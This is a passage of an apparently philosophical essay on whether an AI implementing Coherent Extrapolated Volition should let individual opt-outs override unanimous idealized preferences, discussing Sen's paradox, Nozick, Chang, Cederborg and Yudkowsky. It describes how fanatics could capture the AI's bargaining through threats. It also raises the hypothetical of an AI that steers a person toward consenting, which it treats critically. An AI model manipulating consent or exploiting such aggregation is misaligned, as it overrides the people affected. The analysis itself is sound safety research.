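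Suzumura does use the shared comparisons, though Sen had thought that comparing people's welfare would be little help here. Suzumura lets a protected choice prevail unless the alternative is at least as good for whoever would be worst off, and he proves that this limited guarantee is compatible with weak Pareto. But the solution works by overriding someone's protected choice. Suppose that in the bridge example Tom is worse off than Ruth in every state. Suzumura's rule then selects *q*, and Ruth loses her say over how she sleeps because Tom, who is worse off, minds how she does it.

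### Concern and conviction

Many meddlesome preferences do not rest on a mistake. Ada may be right that perfect memory would make forgiveness harder, and if she is, more knowledge would give her a stronger reason to want Ben not to have it. Ben's wish for Ada may likewise come from knowing her better.

A defender can reply that the idealized Ada also knows about her own distress, and that if she still declines, a thoughtful Ben will accept that the decision is hers. He probably will, but he can accept it and still prefer that she suffer less. Craven describes a man who goes further and takes the other person's side. He prefers yellow socks to green for himself, but would lose two teeth in a fight to protect his neighbour's freedom to choose. If the neighbour likes green, he would rather have 30 teeth and a neighbour in green socks than 32 and a neighbour in yellow ones. An idealized Ben could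 be like him, but only if he valued Ada's freedom more than her relief, and he could be well informed and reason well without doing so.

Moral conviction is harder to idealize away than concern. A thought experiment from the debate over CEV involves two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, whom nobody could tell apart in an ordinary political conversation. Both say that they oppose the suffering of any sentient being. Todd means it, but Jeff mostly wants other people to have the right morality. He is patient with meat-eaters because he assumes that they don't know what happens on factory farms. Then he learns that most of them would keep eating meat even after finding out and thinking it over. He decides that they are bad people who deserve punishment, and that an AI that lets them escape it is also unethical.

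Better information makes Jeff less tolerant, contrary to the usual hope for idealization, because his tolerance depended on the false belief that other people were merely ignorant. Unlike Fred, he has no hidden motive to disown, since he approves of his own severity. One can object that eating meat is not a private matter, because it affects animals. But Jeff also cares about what other people believe, and if anything belongs in a protected sphere, a person's moral beliefs do.

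Jeff could not produce Sen's conflict by himself. Weak Pareto applies only when everyone shares a preference, and the people he wants to punish will not share that one. He shows that a meddlesome demand can survive reflection, but the theorem needs a particular combination of such demands, including at least one preference that the protected people have in common with everybody else. (How much bargaining power a man like Jeff might gain under some versions of CEV is a separate problem.)

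Defenders of CEV can also answer that people like Jeff would be rare. Most moral disagreement seems to come from differences in what people have experienced, learned and thought about. Extrapolation would remove these differences, leaving only the effects of inborn temperament and of the order in which people learned things. This is plausible for opinions people reach by reasoning, since better reasoning can change them, but less so for a direct conviction that anyone who tolerates a certain wrong is wicked. Such a conviction is common and simple, and may not rest on any argument that reflection could correct.

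Convergence would remove the conflict if everyone came to rank all the states identically, but partial convergence can create one. When Ben learned more about Ada's forgetting, agreement about *a* and *b* alone created the conflict.

### Experiments on restricting other people's choices

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, let some participants decide which options others would have when choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The deciders often removed the impatient options, although they could have given advice instead, and they believed that removing them helped. They seemed to want others to live up to the deciders' own ideals, more than to protect them from temptations that the deciders had trouble resisting themselves. These participants were far from idealized, but the result is still awkward for the view that idealization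 would stop people meddling, because CEV is supposed to preserve people's ideals and even bring people closer to them.

Other results are more encouraging. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling and colleagues, 2023) asked large samples of Americans whether to intervene when someone misunderstood the options and was about to choose wrongly as a result. A large majority would give the person the correct information, but only a minority would take the choice away. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) varied how much the chooser knew, and found that interventions fell by more than half when the chooser was fully informed. If this carried over to CEV, where everybody is well informed, most people who now interfere to prevent mistakes would no longer have a reason to. The rest would be people who, like Jeff, interfere even when they know that the chooser understands the options.

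All three experiments involve modest stakes and mostly strangers, whereas Ada and Ben are friends deciding about their own minds. The experiments also leave out reflection by the person who wants to interfere, which is the part of idealization that matters most here. A direct test would measure how strongly people want to restrict someone else's private choice, let them hear that person's reasons and argue about it for some time, and then measure again. No such experiment seems to have been published.

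## The view that protected choices limit what unanimity can justify

If people can still have conflicts like Ada and Ben's after reflection, an AI will sometimes have to break one of its two commitments. Some writers would have it respect the protected choice even when this goes against a unanimous preference. Ada would then decline the enhancement, Ben would take it, and the AI would accept the result, *b*, although both of them prefer *a*, in which only Ada has the enhancement.

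### Rights before rankings

Nozick gave the simplest version of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought Sen wrongly treated a right to choose between two alternatives as a power to fix their order in a social ranking. For Nozick, people exercise their rights first, and a social ranking may then guide the choice among the remaining alternatives. If I have the right to live in New York or Massachusetts and I choose Massachusetts, my choice removes every alternative in which I live in New York before the ranking is made.

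Ada's refusal removes *a* and *d*, and Ben's acceptance removes *a* and *c*. Only *b* remains, so there is nothing left to rank. If the town also had to choose whether to build a bridge, two states would remain, *b* with a bridge and *b* without one, and the AI could follow everyone's idealized preferences between them. The AI can always respect weak Pareto among the remaining states. It ignores a unanimous preference only when following it would bring back a state that somebody's choice has removed.

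This procedure always leaves at least one possible state, provided that each person's choice settles only that person's own affairs, because any combination of such choices is possible. Game forms, which developed from Nozick's idea, avoid the contradiction over matching walls for the same reason.

Nozick adds that ranking all the states first would change nothing. Even if the AI puts *a* at the top, it must still bring about the highest-ranked state that nobody's choice has excluded, which is *b*. He rejects the reverse order, in which society settles on the top-ranked state and people then use their rights within it. If the AI settled on *a* and Ada remained free to decline, she could turn *a* into something else, so somebody would have to stop her to keep *a*.

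Nozick asks, "How else can one cope with Sen's result?" Gibbard published one answer in the same year. Nozick accepts voluntary exchange, since he complains that a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". On this view, Ada and Ben could reach *a* by making a contract, but the AI may not impose *a* on them on the ground that both prefer it. Nozick says more about how a right constrains a choice than about why it should prevail over an agreement that includes the people who hold the right. Showing that it should prevail requires an argument about the agreement itself.

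### What a shared preference rests on

As the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Sen compared two ways a poor man might gain at a rich man's expense. In one, the government gives him some of the rich man's money. In the other, it lets him torture the rich man for pleasure. Suppose each man is exactly as satisfied in the first case as in the second. A welfarist criterion, which ranks outcomes only by how satisfied each person is, would rank the two cases equally. Sen thought that the source of people's satisfaction should also count.

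Weak Pareto is a mild form of welfarism because, whenever everybody ranks two states the same way, it makes all information except those rankings irrelevant. Sen called it unacceptable "as a universal rule", though he conceded there was something "very central" in the idea that a community cannot reject preferences all its members share. In the torture example, the rich man objects to being tortured, so the example gives a reason to examine people's motives when somebody loses. Examining them when nobody objects requires a further argument.

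The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin supplied such an argument. Weak Pareto applies whether people agree for the same reasons or for different ones, and Mongin called agreement for different reasons "spurious unanimity". His objection is strongest under uncertainty, where people can disagree about both the facts and what matters, and the two disagreements cancel out. Suppose Ruth and Tom both want a new road near their village. Ruth wants more visitors and expects the road to bring them, while Tom wants fewer and expects it to take them elsewhere. Once an AI tells them both what the road will do, one of them will change sides. Idealization therefore ends this kind of agreement, as it does for the duellists.

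Full information does not end every agreement that rests on opposed reasons. Ada and Ben both prefer *a* to *b*, but Ada thinks perfect memory is harmful and wants it where it will do the least harm, while Ben thinks it is beneficial and wants it where it will do the most good. They disagree partly about facts, such as how far perfect recall makes forgiveness harder. Once they know the answer, they may still disagree about how much easy forgiveness is worth compared with an accurate memory. They would then still both prefer *a* to *b* because of opposite values.

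Opposite values alone can't discredit an agreement, because ordinary trade depends on them. If I swap my apples for your pears because I prefer pears and you prefer apples, there is nothing spurious about the swap. In that trade, though, each of us is deciding only about our own fruit. Ada and Ben would each prefer *b* to *a* if they considered only their own memory, but they agree on *a* because each cares more about the other's memory.

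Chang replies that this is for them to decide. Ada's wishes about Ben outweigh her wishes about herself only because she ranks them that way, and an AI that disregards her ranking treats her priorities as mistaken. This is a good reply. Mixed motives make the agreement less impressive, but they don't show that the AI should ignore it.

### Influence over preferences about oneself

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be safe to give a superintelligence, focuses on an earlier stage, when the AI acquires preferences about a person. He first criticized a later version of CEV that Yudkowsky proposed, in which each person has a delegate in a kind of parliament. The delegates negotiate assuming that a lottery among their votes will decide the outcome, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise with a small minority.

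Cederborg noticed that this arrangement gives a malicious person more bargaining power the more harm he wants to do. Bill believes that everyone else deserves to suffer, and his delegate will vote to make them suffer unless they offer him something better. Suppose his vote has one chance in a thousand of deciding the outcome. If he would do each person one unit of harm, each loses only a thousandth of a unit in expectation and will concede very little. If he would do each of them a million units of harm, each will give up as much as a thousand units to change his vote.

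Cederborg's proposed repair was for the AI to take a preference about Steve into account only if it amounts to concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI's doing so. This rule excludes Bill's wishes, and it would also exclude Jeff's wish to punish people who eat meat.

The rule helps less with Sen's problem. Ben wants Ada to have the enhancement for her own sake, so his preference counts. Ada's preference about Ben comes mainly from worry about what his perfect memory would do to their friendship, not from concern for him, and he would probably not approve of the AI counting it. Without her preference, they no longer agree on *a*, so unanimity does not rule out *b*. But in the other version of the case, each wants to decline and wants the other to accept. If both have kind motives, their preferences about each other both count, and the cycle returns.

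In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg states a more general requirement that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. He considers this necessary for safety but not sufficient. He argues that a clever AI is good at getting around constraints, so it is hard to protect someone from an AI that already wants to harm them. An opt-out may come too late for the same reason. An AI that wanted Ada to have the enhancement and needed her consent would have a motive to steer her toward giving it.

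Cederborg argues that no AI that does what a group wants can also give each person meaningful influence over its preferences about that person. In his example, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes doing so. Everyone else wants him to stop being that sort of person, and the AI could alter him without side effects. They all feel equally strongly, agree about everything else, have no views about individual autonomy, and accept that the will of the group is to put a stop to it. Cederborg concludes that any AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave, and that any AI that gives Dave meaningful influence over its preferences about him will leave him alone.

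This conflict differs from Sen's. Dave objects to the change, so the preference for it is not unanimous and weak Pareto does not apply. An AI could protect Dave alone and still satisfy weak Pareto for every possible profile. Protecting him conflicts instead with the principle that agreement among *nearly* everyone is enough. CEV accepts that principle, so Dave's case challenges CEV more directly than Sen's theorem does, although the theorem has weaker premises.

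Real people do care about autonomy, as a defender of CEV might point out, but Cederborg, like Sen, needs only one possible set of preferences to show that two guarantees are incompatible. A defender could better reply that a group wants something only if every member wants it, so the group has no wish about Dave. An AI that followed this rule would have very little guidance. Cederborg makes a related point about a proposal to let the delegates consider only changes that leave nobody worse off. He argues that among billions of people, every course of action, including doing nothing, leaves somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no options to discuss.

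### Boundaries between people

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, explains why even a benevolent AI might threaten protected spheres. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips, spend their money on them, and keep neat stacks of boxes in their garages. Most liberals would leave these people alone, just as they would people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. But most theories of how good the whole world is imply that the space in those garages could hold something better.

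Carlsmith thinks boundaries have exceptions. Nobody may torture a child in their own living room, and genocide inside a country can justify crossing its borders. He observes that such exceptions often serve to prevent a worse violation. By that standard, the AI would have no ground for imposing *a* on Ada and Ben, because *b* violates nobody's boundary, even though both of them like it less than *a*.

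In a series of essays from 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that utility theory lacks a concept of boundaries and needs one, and he tried to describe boundaries without starting from anyone's moral opinions. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin and a country has a border, and in each case the inside and the outside affect each other mainly through that layer. If boundaries exist in the causal structure of the world, an AI might be able to find them without a theory of rights. It would find that Ada's memory is inside her boundary. But the sound of Dave's knuckles crosses other people's boundaries whenever they hear it, and so does every conversation, so someone still has to decide which crossings need permission.

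Goldstein and Salib give a more political defence in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), arguing that markets and democratic government would remain the best institutions even in a far future with superintelligent AI. They consider an AI that does millions of years' worth of moral reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people reject. Society could force everyone to obey, which they call the illiberal option. In the liberal alternative, the AI may defend its ideals in public but has no special power to put them into practice. They admit that the AI might convince hardly anyone.

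Supporters of CEV could answer that its conclusions would be people's own, worked out further, and not the ideals of a machine. People who don't recognize those conclusions as their own would have to take that on trust.

Goldstein and Salib's argument gives less support to the view that rights override unanimity than it might seem to. They favour liberal institutions because they expect such institutions to produce the most social welfare, which they measure largely by how far people get what they prefer. On that basis, Ada should keep her right to refuse because such rights usually leave people better satisfied, which is no reason to uphold the right when everybody would be better satisfied without it. *The technology of liberalism*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, warns against relying on this connection between rights and welfare. Maximizing welfare and protecting spheres of freedom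 have mostly required the same reforms, such as abolishing slavery, but the two aims conflict in extreme conditions, which very powerful AI may create.

### What everyone loses

An AI that follows this view will sometimes leave people with a result that they all, on reflection, rank below another it could have brought about. The problem also arises outside Sen's conditions. In 2001, the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved that, given two modest assumptions, any criterion that gives weight to something other than how satisfied people are can conflict with weak Pareto.

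Their proof can use a single refusal. Suppose that in state *L* the AI respects Ada's refusal, and that in state *M* it overrides her but makes up for it in other ways, so that everyone, including Ada, is exactly as satisfied in *M* as in *L*. A criterion that values respect for refusals puts *L* above *M*. Now let *M+* be the same as *M* except that everyone has a little more money. The argument then has three steps:

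- Everyone prefers *M+* to *M*, assuming that everyone likes having more money. Since everyone is equally satisfied in *L* and *M*, everyone also prefers *M+* to *L*.
- If the criterion responds gradually to changes in money, a small enough sum will not cancel the advantage of *L* over *M*, so the criterion still puts *L* above *M+*.
- The criterion therefore ranks *L* above a state that everyone prefers to it, which violates weak Pareto.

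Kaplow and Shavell concluded that anyone who accepts weak Pareto should give no weight to fairness, which they take to include rights. They also thought violating weak Pareto was hard to defend, since it hurts even the person the principle of fairness was supposed to help.

Chang replies that a sensible theory of fairness contains several principles and can put weak Pareto first. Fairness then affects the ranking only when people disagree. In the example, *L* still ranks above *M*, but *M+* ranks above *L* however small the extra sum is. The criterion no longer responds gradually to money, so the second step of the proof fails.

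Kaplow and Shavell find such jumps odd. Suppose a reform benefits everybody, though one person gains only a penny. Under Chang's theory, fairness is irrelevant to this reform but becomes relevant if we change it so that this person loses a penny instead, a difference of only two pennies. Chang answers that only the altered reform makes someone bear a loss, however small, to satisfy other people's wishes. That difference is real, and his reply succeeds against the claim that weak Pareto leaves no room for fairness.

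Chang's theory gives less to people who want an opt-out. A version in which fairness counts only what people want for themselves would protect Dave, because he would lose by the change and the others' wishes about his character would not count. For Ada and Ben, this standard of fairness ranks *b* first, since each gets what they want for their own memory, and *a* last, since neither does. But both prefer *a* to *b*, so Chang's procedure moves *a* from last place to first. Someone worried mainly about cases like Dave's can therefore keep weak Pareto, but someone who wants Ada's refusal to hold whatever she and Ben prefer overall has to reject it.

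Chang would describe *a* as the result of a waiver, and adds that if Ada turned down the trade, her refusal would show that she did not really prefer *a*. That inference holds if Ada rejects a binding deal. It fails if the AI simply asks her yes or no, because declining is better for her whatever Ben does, even though she prefers *a* to *b*. Chang also acknowledges that his solution depends on the preferences people reveal in their choices. If weak Pareto applied to their "true" preferences instead, it could require a trade that they refuse. An AI that follows idealized preferences would apply weak Pareto in that way.

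Hockett (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, questions whether anyone can avoid such conflicts. He argues that people who recommend a policy put their own principles ahead of any preferences inconsistent with them, since otherwise they would only be reporting what people want. Every recommendation can therefore conflict with weak Pareto, including the recommendation to satisfy people's preferences. His argument applies to designers who would make an AI follow unanimous preferences even if everyone came to want it to stop. It applies less clearly to CEV, which is supposed to let people's volitions rewrite it. And even if every principle can sometimes hurt everybody, we can still object to one that does so often.

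A better defence of protecting Ada's choice even against unanimity is that, if she says no, she can check whether the AI obeyed her by checking whether her memory stayed as it was. She has no comparable way to check the AI's claim that she and everyone else would, on full reflection, prefer something else. A guarantee that lapses whenever the AI reports unanimity is only as reliable as those reports. Designers therefore have a reason to make the opt-out unconditional even if they believe real unanimity should override it, though this reason weakens as the AI's estimates become easier to verify.

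The loss from protecting choices can also grow with the number of people. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a private habit that benefits that person by 1 and harms each of the others by 0.01. If everyone keeps the habit, each gains 1 and loses 9.99, so all of them would prefer that nobody had it. Yet each does better by keeping it, whatever the others do. If the habit is in everyone's protected sphere, the AI must let them keep making each other worse off. If the habit's effects on others mean that it isn't a private matter, Ada could argue the same about Ben's memory.

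### Who draws the borders

Hardly any choice affects only the person who makes it, so one might try to ignore effects that depend entirely on other people's disapproval. That would protect Dave, whose neighbours object to what sort of person he is and not to the noise. It would not clearly protect Ben, because Ada expects him to remember every quarrel and bring it up, which would affect her even if she didn't disapprove of the enhancement.

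Goldstein and Salib treat harmful effects on others as failures to bargain. They expect AI to make it easier to bargain and to measure and tax the harmful effects that remain. But people can bargain only once they know who starts with which right. If Ben is entitled to the enhancement, Ada has to offer him something to do without it, but if Ada is entitled to a friend who forgets, Ben has to offer her something to accept the enhancement. Easier bargaining might lead to the same decision about his memory, but the initial rights still determine who has to compensate whom.

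Carlsmith admits that an ethics of boundaries raises hard questions about when something becomes someone's, whether wild animals own their territory, and what justifies taxation. A commenter on his essay, tailcalled, pointed out that parents decide what their children eat and whether they go to school or get vaccinated, so boundaries alone cannot explain why abusing a child is different. tailcalled also noted that an AI devoted to guarding boundaries would give people a reason to describe anything they wanted as a boundary violation.

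Borders that make sense now may also stop making sense. *The technology of liberalism* gives the example of computing power. Letting people do whatever they like with their own computers may be harmless today, but if those computers could one day run minds that suffer, society would want to know what was happening on them. The essay concludes that making rights impossible to change itself locks in the values of one period.

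Somebody therefore has to draw the borders and redraw them later. An AI could probably foresee the effects of each border better than anyone else. But *The Solved World*, an essay published on Substack, calls areas of freedom that an AI has chosen to preserve "enclosures", however large and comfortable they are, because the AI has decided the conditions under which people act. This objection is weaker if people draw the borders themselves. Constitutions already place some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking, and Goldstein and Salib cite the US Bill of Rights as a model for protecting minorities once AIs can vote.

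Designers could follow that model by protecting a small core, such as each person's body and mind, and leaving everything else to laws that people can change. This would deal with many hard cases, including habits that harm neighbours. It would not help with Ada and Ben, because even the smallest core should include a person's own memory.

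## The view that the aggregate should decide which choices are protected

Yudkowsky would leave even this small core out of the starting design. He expects people to end up with something like a bill of rights, but he wants it to come from the aggregate of everyone's idealized preferences. The AI would then protect Ada's right to refuse the enhancement because people agreed, on reflection, that it should.

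### Why people should start together

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered an AI that would extrapolate each person's wishes separately and give everyone their own wish. He thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting one. He calls it a one-way hatch because people who start together can later agree to separate into individual spheres, but those who start in separate spheres have no procedure for changing how the programmers drew the spheres or how the spheres interact. The programmers' mistakes would therefore last forever.

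Suppose the programmers put everything about a person's memory into that person's sphere, and perfect memory later turns out to ruin most friendships. Nearly everyone might then want to move the border, but anyone who gained from the existing border could refuse, and the AI would have to respect that.

The programmers would also have to decide who counts as an individual. An infant's volition, extrapolated alone, might lead to an enormously capable infant rather than an adult, because the idea that infants should grow up comes from their parents. People with Alzheimer's disease might lack the mental complexity to want what others would call a rescue. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know what an AI should do for them, but he objects that giving each individual a separate sphere settles the question before anyone has thought about it enough. People who start with a collective design could decide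 it later, along with whether to make chimpanzees citizens.

He also doubts that people should always need consent to affect one another. He once thought they should, even for the smallest touch, but by 2004 he believed that banning all effects without consent would remove much of human nature. If Ben takes the enhancement, his friendship with Ada changes whether or not she agrees, so a strict ban would let her veto the change to his memory.

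The aggregate could also close the hatch. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 percent of humanity formed one coherent block, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, who would then have no way to reopen the question. The hatch is therefore a good reason to start with the aggregate only if billions of idealized people are less likely than a few programmers to make a permanent mistake. That is plausible, but it rests on a guess about what those people would want.

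### A starting procedure and a place to live

Yudkowsky distinguishes the procedure that the programmers switch on from the society that people might eventually live in. The procedure only has to determine what people want to replace it with. He hopes that in the eventual society the AI will set background rules, much like laws of nature, rather than optimize every detail of people's lives. The rules should be few enough to learn and clear enough that people can predict what will happen.

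He keeps such hopes out of the starting procedure because they are guesses, they complicate it, and a rule is harder to remove later than to add. A decent procedure should also produce them without help. All these reasons apply equally to opt-outs.

His original rules did give refusals some protection, because they made coherence easier to counter than to create. Firm opposition from Ada and a few others might therefore stop the AI from giving her the enhancement.

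But the rule gives extra weight to every objection, including objections about somebody else. Ada's objection to Ben's enhancement would carry extra weight, which pushes the AI towards *c*, where neither is enhanced. That is Ada's favourite state and Ben's least favourite. The rule could also let a stubborn minority block an agreement to create opt-outs.

Yudkowsky soon moved this rule out of the starting procedure. The extra weight for refusals might therefore also be missing when Ada most needs it, while people's combined volitions determine the rules that will replace the procedure.

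### Why people might agree to protect each other

The best case for relying on the aggregate starts with Yudkowsky's reply to Christian Rovner, who had told him he was uneasy about a design in which a majority could override somebody's rights. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can find those rights only in people's minds. If nearly everyone believes, on reflection, that only Ada should decide about her memory, the AI will discover this. Programmers who write that rule in when hardly anyone believes it are imposing a minority's opinion on the rest of humanity.

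He tests this by imagining programmers from al-Qaeda building a superintelligence. We would want them not to build their own morality into it, and the only advice they might accept is advice that we would follow too. He guesses that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

People would also probably agree to protect some choices. Almost everyone has private matters in which others would like to interfere, and nobody can count on always being in the majority. Two people who would each like to control the other may still prefer a world in which neither can. Yudkowsky thinks people may even make their bill of rights permanent. That would also be a one-way step, but they would take it after far more thought than any programmer could give it.

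Rovner replied that he wanted a minority to have power only over themselves, not over others. Yudkowsky said this amounts to a design made of individual spheres. That is true, but such a design is not as intrusive as a moral code. The al-Qaeda test seems to support Rovner. If al-Qaeda programmers were about to start a superintelligence, we would surely ask them to let us refuse what it does to our own bodies and minds. Ada also needs the guarantee most if people would not agree to protect her, or if the AI has misjudged what they would agree to.

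### Agreement on a rule and agreement on its result

Suppose that Ada and Ben, who expect to face hundreds of choices about their own minds, do both favour a rule under which each person's answer settles what happens to that person. They also both prefer *a*, where only Ada has the enhancement, to *b*, where only Ben has it. Ada declines and Ben accepts, so the rule produces *b*. Suzumura's example about religion and the book has the same structure. The two agreements conflict, so the designer of an AI meant to follow people's agreement must specify which one governs.

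Yudkowsky's design suggests putting agreement on rules before agreement on outcomes. The AI first works out what people would want it to become, and its successor then acts on the rules they chose. If those rules protect both choices, the successor brings about *b* without checking whether everyone would prefer another outcome.

This settles less than it seems to, because people could also choose a rule that protects each person's choice unless everyone prefers some other outcome to the one their choices would produce. In Ada and Ben's case, this rule gives *a*. If they care only about outcomes, and the two rules give the same results everywhere else, both prefer the rule with the exception. The aggregate would then protect Ada's refusal except in the kind of case that Sen's theorem is about.

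Ada and Ben would choose the plain rule only if they had some further reason to want it, and they may well have one. Ada could not predict when the exception would override her refusal, because that would depend on what Ben's idealized self wanted. That unpredictability fits poorly with Yudkowsky's hope for rules that people can learn and predict. She may also value being the one who decides. But these reasons have to outweigh what she and Ben lose by getting *b* instead of *a*, and a designer who leaves the matter to the aggregate cannot guarantee that they will.

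### Including how a state came about

If people care about who decides, a complete description of a social state ought to include it. State *a* then splits in two, since Ada and Ben might reach it through their own answers or the AI might impose it. Suppose that both of them rank three of the more detailed states in this order, from best to worst:

- *a*, through their own free answers
- *b*, through their own free answers
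- *a*, because the AI imposed it

Both now prefer *b* to the only version of *a* that the AI could bring about by itself. They still like the first state best, but the AI cannot produce it by dictating their answers, because those answers would not be free. By leaving them to choose, the AI follows both their agreement on the rule and their agreement about the states it can bring about, so the two no longer conflict.

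It disappears only for people with rankings like these. Ada and Ben might instead care so much about who has the enhancement that they would rather have *a* imposed on them than reach *b* through their own choices. The AI would then face the same two agreements as before.

The extra detail doesn't avoid Sen's theorem either, because the theorem holds however fully the states are described. Ada and Ben could reach four states by answering freely. Only Ada's private matters still differ between the state in which she accepts and Ben declines and the state in which both decline. If Ada is decisive over such pairs and Ben is decisive over his, their original rankings produce the original cycle. An AI can avoid the cycle by treating the four states as results for Ada and Ben to produce, and not as options for itself. But this is the game-form view again, which still leads to *b*.

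More detailed states also allow more meddlesome preferences. A man who wants his neighbour to give up a habit may want the AI to force the neighbour to quit, and may be disappointed if the neighbour quits willingly.

### How a few people could capture the aggregate

Whether the aggregate would reflect what most people care about, as assumed so far, depends on how the AI combines conflicting volitions. In the parliament of delegates that Yudkowsky proposed, people like Bill, who wants everyone else to suffer, would gain bargaining power from their malice.

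The parliament comes from work on moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is true can imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its plausibility. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, credit the idea to Nick Bostrom. In the version they favour, the delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In the version for CEV, the delegates represent people and only act as if such a lottery will decide.

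The result of any negotiation depends on what happens if it fails. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) calls that outcome the disagreement point. An agreement has to be at least as good for every party as the disagreement point, and a party that would gain little from agreement can hold out for more. In the parliament for CEV, delegates who fail to agree all vote for their own favourite futures, and each expects an equal chance of winning, so the disagreement point is a lottery that makes one random delegate dictator.

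Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* gives an extreme case of this. A few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want them to suffer the worst possible punishment, and the only compromise the fanatics' delegates will accept is a lesser punishment. Almost everyone's delegate then votes to punish the person it represents, and that punishment can still be horrific as long as the AI can think of something far worse. An AI that could detect bluffs would not help, because the fanatics are not bluffing.

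Yudkowsky accepted this criticism in a note he added to Arbital's page on CEV in 2023. In his example, 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves. Suppose that the other 99 percent would all create heaven, and that an ordinary person values heaven at 1 and an empty future at 0. The table shows how the value of disagreement changes as hell gets worse.

| How bad hell is, if heaven is worth 1 | Value of disagreement to an ordinary person | Most they would give up from heaven to avoid it |
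|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 | 1.01 |

The last row is Yudkowsky's case. Disagreement there is worse than an empty future, so ordinary people would let the 1 percent use all the world's resources in exchange for not being harmed. A smaller group could get this much only if hell were worse. For one person in a million, hell would have to be about a million times as bad as heaven is good.

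Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start the bargaining from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

If opt-outs come only from the aggregate, people could bargain them away. Ada would give up her right to refuse if that made hell less likely. If she had the right before the bargaining began, not even a dictator could touch her body or mind, and the fanatics would have much less to threaten her with. They could still threaten to harm others she would care about. In one of Cederborg's examples, the AI creates vast numbers of new minds, designed so that each heretic will care about them as much as possible, and makes those minds suffer.

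### Attempts to repair the bargaining

Removing the lottery would stop the fanatics but leave the majority unconstrained. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that if 51 percent of people agreed about everything, they could then have the AI do whatever they liked to the other 49 percent. They would not have to want it much. In ordinary politics, a majority that persecutes half the country risks a civil war, so it rarely acts on a faint wish to do so. A superintelligence could carry out the same wish without loss or risk to the majority.

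Another method scores how strongly people feel about each option, rescales each person's scores to have the same variance (a measure of spread), and adds them up. Cederborg objects that this hands control to anyone with sufficiently extreme preferences. Suppose Bob cares about only one of *N* options and finds the rest equally worthless, while ordinary people like half the options and dislike the rest. After rescaling, the gap between Bob's best and worst options is about √*N*, and an ordinary person's gap is 2. Once there are more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, Bob outweighs eight billion people who all oppose him. There are far more options than that if they include every possible design for a successor AI.

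The designers could also choose a different disagreement point. One option Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention is giving each party its worst available outcome, which would make the threat of hell larger. Another is doing nothing, which would let anyone who likes that outcome best block every proposal.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that when the parties are moral theories, there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement, so someone has to pick a disagreement point that gives sensible results. The same is true of delegates who exist only in an AI's calculations. This weakens Yudkowsky's case for leaving rights out of the design, because the programmers must still choose a disagreement point, and that choice may determine whether people end up with any rights.

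Arbital describes a safeguard against a different danger, that most people turn out to be selfish and would, for example, happily own artificial people as slaves. The AI would first work out everyone's CEV, then check whether the extrapolated volitions of the people who contributed to the project would accept the result as a whole. If not, the AI would start again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. It would check the second result in the same way and shut down if that was rejected too.

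This might prevent a catastrophe, but the AI must also combine the contributors' volitions, so the problem of choosing a method remains on a smaller scale. The filter might also fail to remove someone who wants to punish people for the good of their souls, since he cares about their welfare. And the contributors judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, so they would probably allow a wonderful future in which the AI enhanced Ada against her will.

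The 2004 essay has a simpler check. One tolerant person, the Last Judge, looks at the predicted result and can only approve it or stop the AI. But Yudkowsky expects that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people today, as the year 2000 would have horrified most people in 1800. The judge would have to tell that kind of horror from a sign of a real problem, and could save Ada's opt-out only by rejecting the whole result.

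Cederborg's own fix ignores hostile preferences about Steve unless Steve approves of counting them. This removes the fanatics' threat directly by giving each person a protection that the group cannot vote to remove.

Designers could try to combine the two approaches by protecting everyone's body and mind from the start and letting people remove the protection later. Yudkowsky's hatch could then be used both to add protections and to remove them. But the designers would have to decide who could remove a protection. If a large majority could, Ada would keep her opt-out only as long as the majority let her. If each person could remove only their own, she would be safe from the majority, but nobody could correct a badly drawn border without the consent of everyone it protected.

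## Whether an opt-out follows actual or idealized preferences

Even if only Ada can remove her own protection, the designers have to specify what counts as a refusal. The AI could go by the answer she gives, or by the answer she would give if she knew more and had thought about it longer. The designers face the same choice when they specify what counts as unanimity, and the two choices can differ.

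| Unanimity follows | Opt-outs follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| idealized preferences | idealized preferences | Sen's theorem applies as it stands |
| actual preferences | actual preferences | Sen's theorem applies as it stands |
| idealized preferences | actual preferences | one protected person is enough for a contradiction |

In the first two rows, the AI combines a single profile, as in Sen's proof. *On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, a short post proposing an alternative to CEV, belongs in the second row. The AI it describes would give people accurate facts, valid inferences and the best plans for their current values, but only the people themselves could change those values.

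The third row is probably what most people would expect from CEV with an opt-out. The AI works out what humanity would want on reflection, and each person can still say no. (Actual unanimity with idealized opt-outs fails in the same way, but it would not suit an AI that is supposed to follow idealized preferences.)

### A contradiction with one protected person

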